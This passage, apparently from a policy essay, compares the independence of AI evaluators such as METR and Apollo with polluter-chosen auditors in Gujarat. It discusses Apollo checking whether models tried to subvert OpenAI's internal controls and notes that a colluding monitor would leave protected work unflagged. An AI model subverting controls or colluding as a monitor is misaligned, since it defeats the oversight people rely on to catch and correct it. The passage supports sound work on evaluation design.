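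Both companies choose their own assessors, as the polluting plants in Gujarat once did. METR avoids one of the problems in Gujarat by taking no payment from the companies, but it needs their permission for access. Wijk and colleagues write that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgement calls about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. An assessor appointed by a third party, with a legal right of access, would have less reason for this worry.

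Apollo's assignment is the most directly relevant to collusion. It will assess whether models have tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI has promised material that includes its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. A colluding monitor would not have flagged the work it was protecting, so Apollo would also need a random sample of unflagged work.
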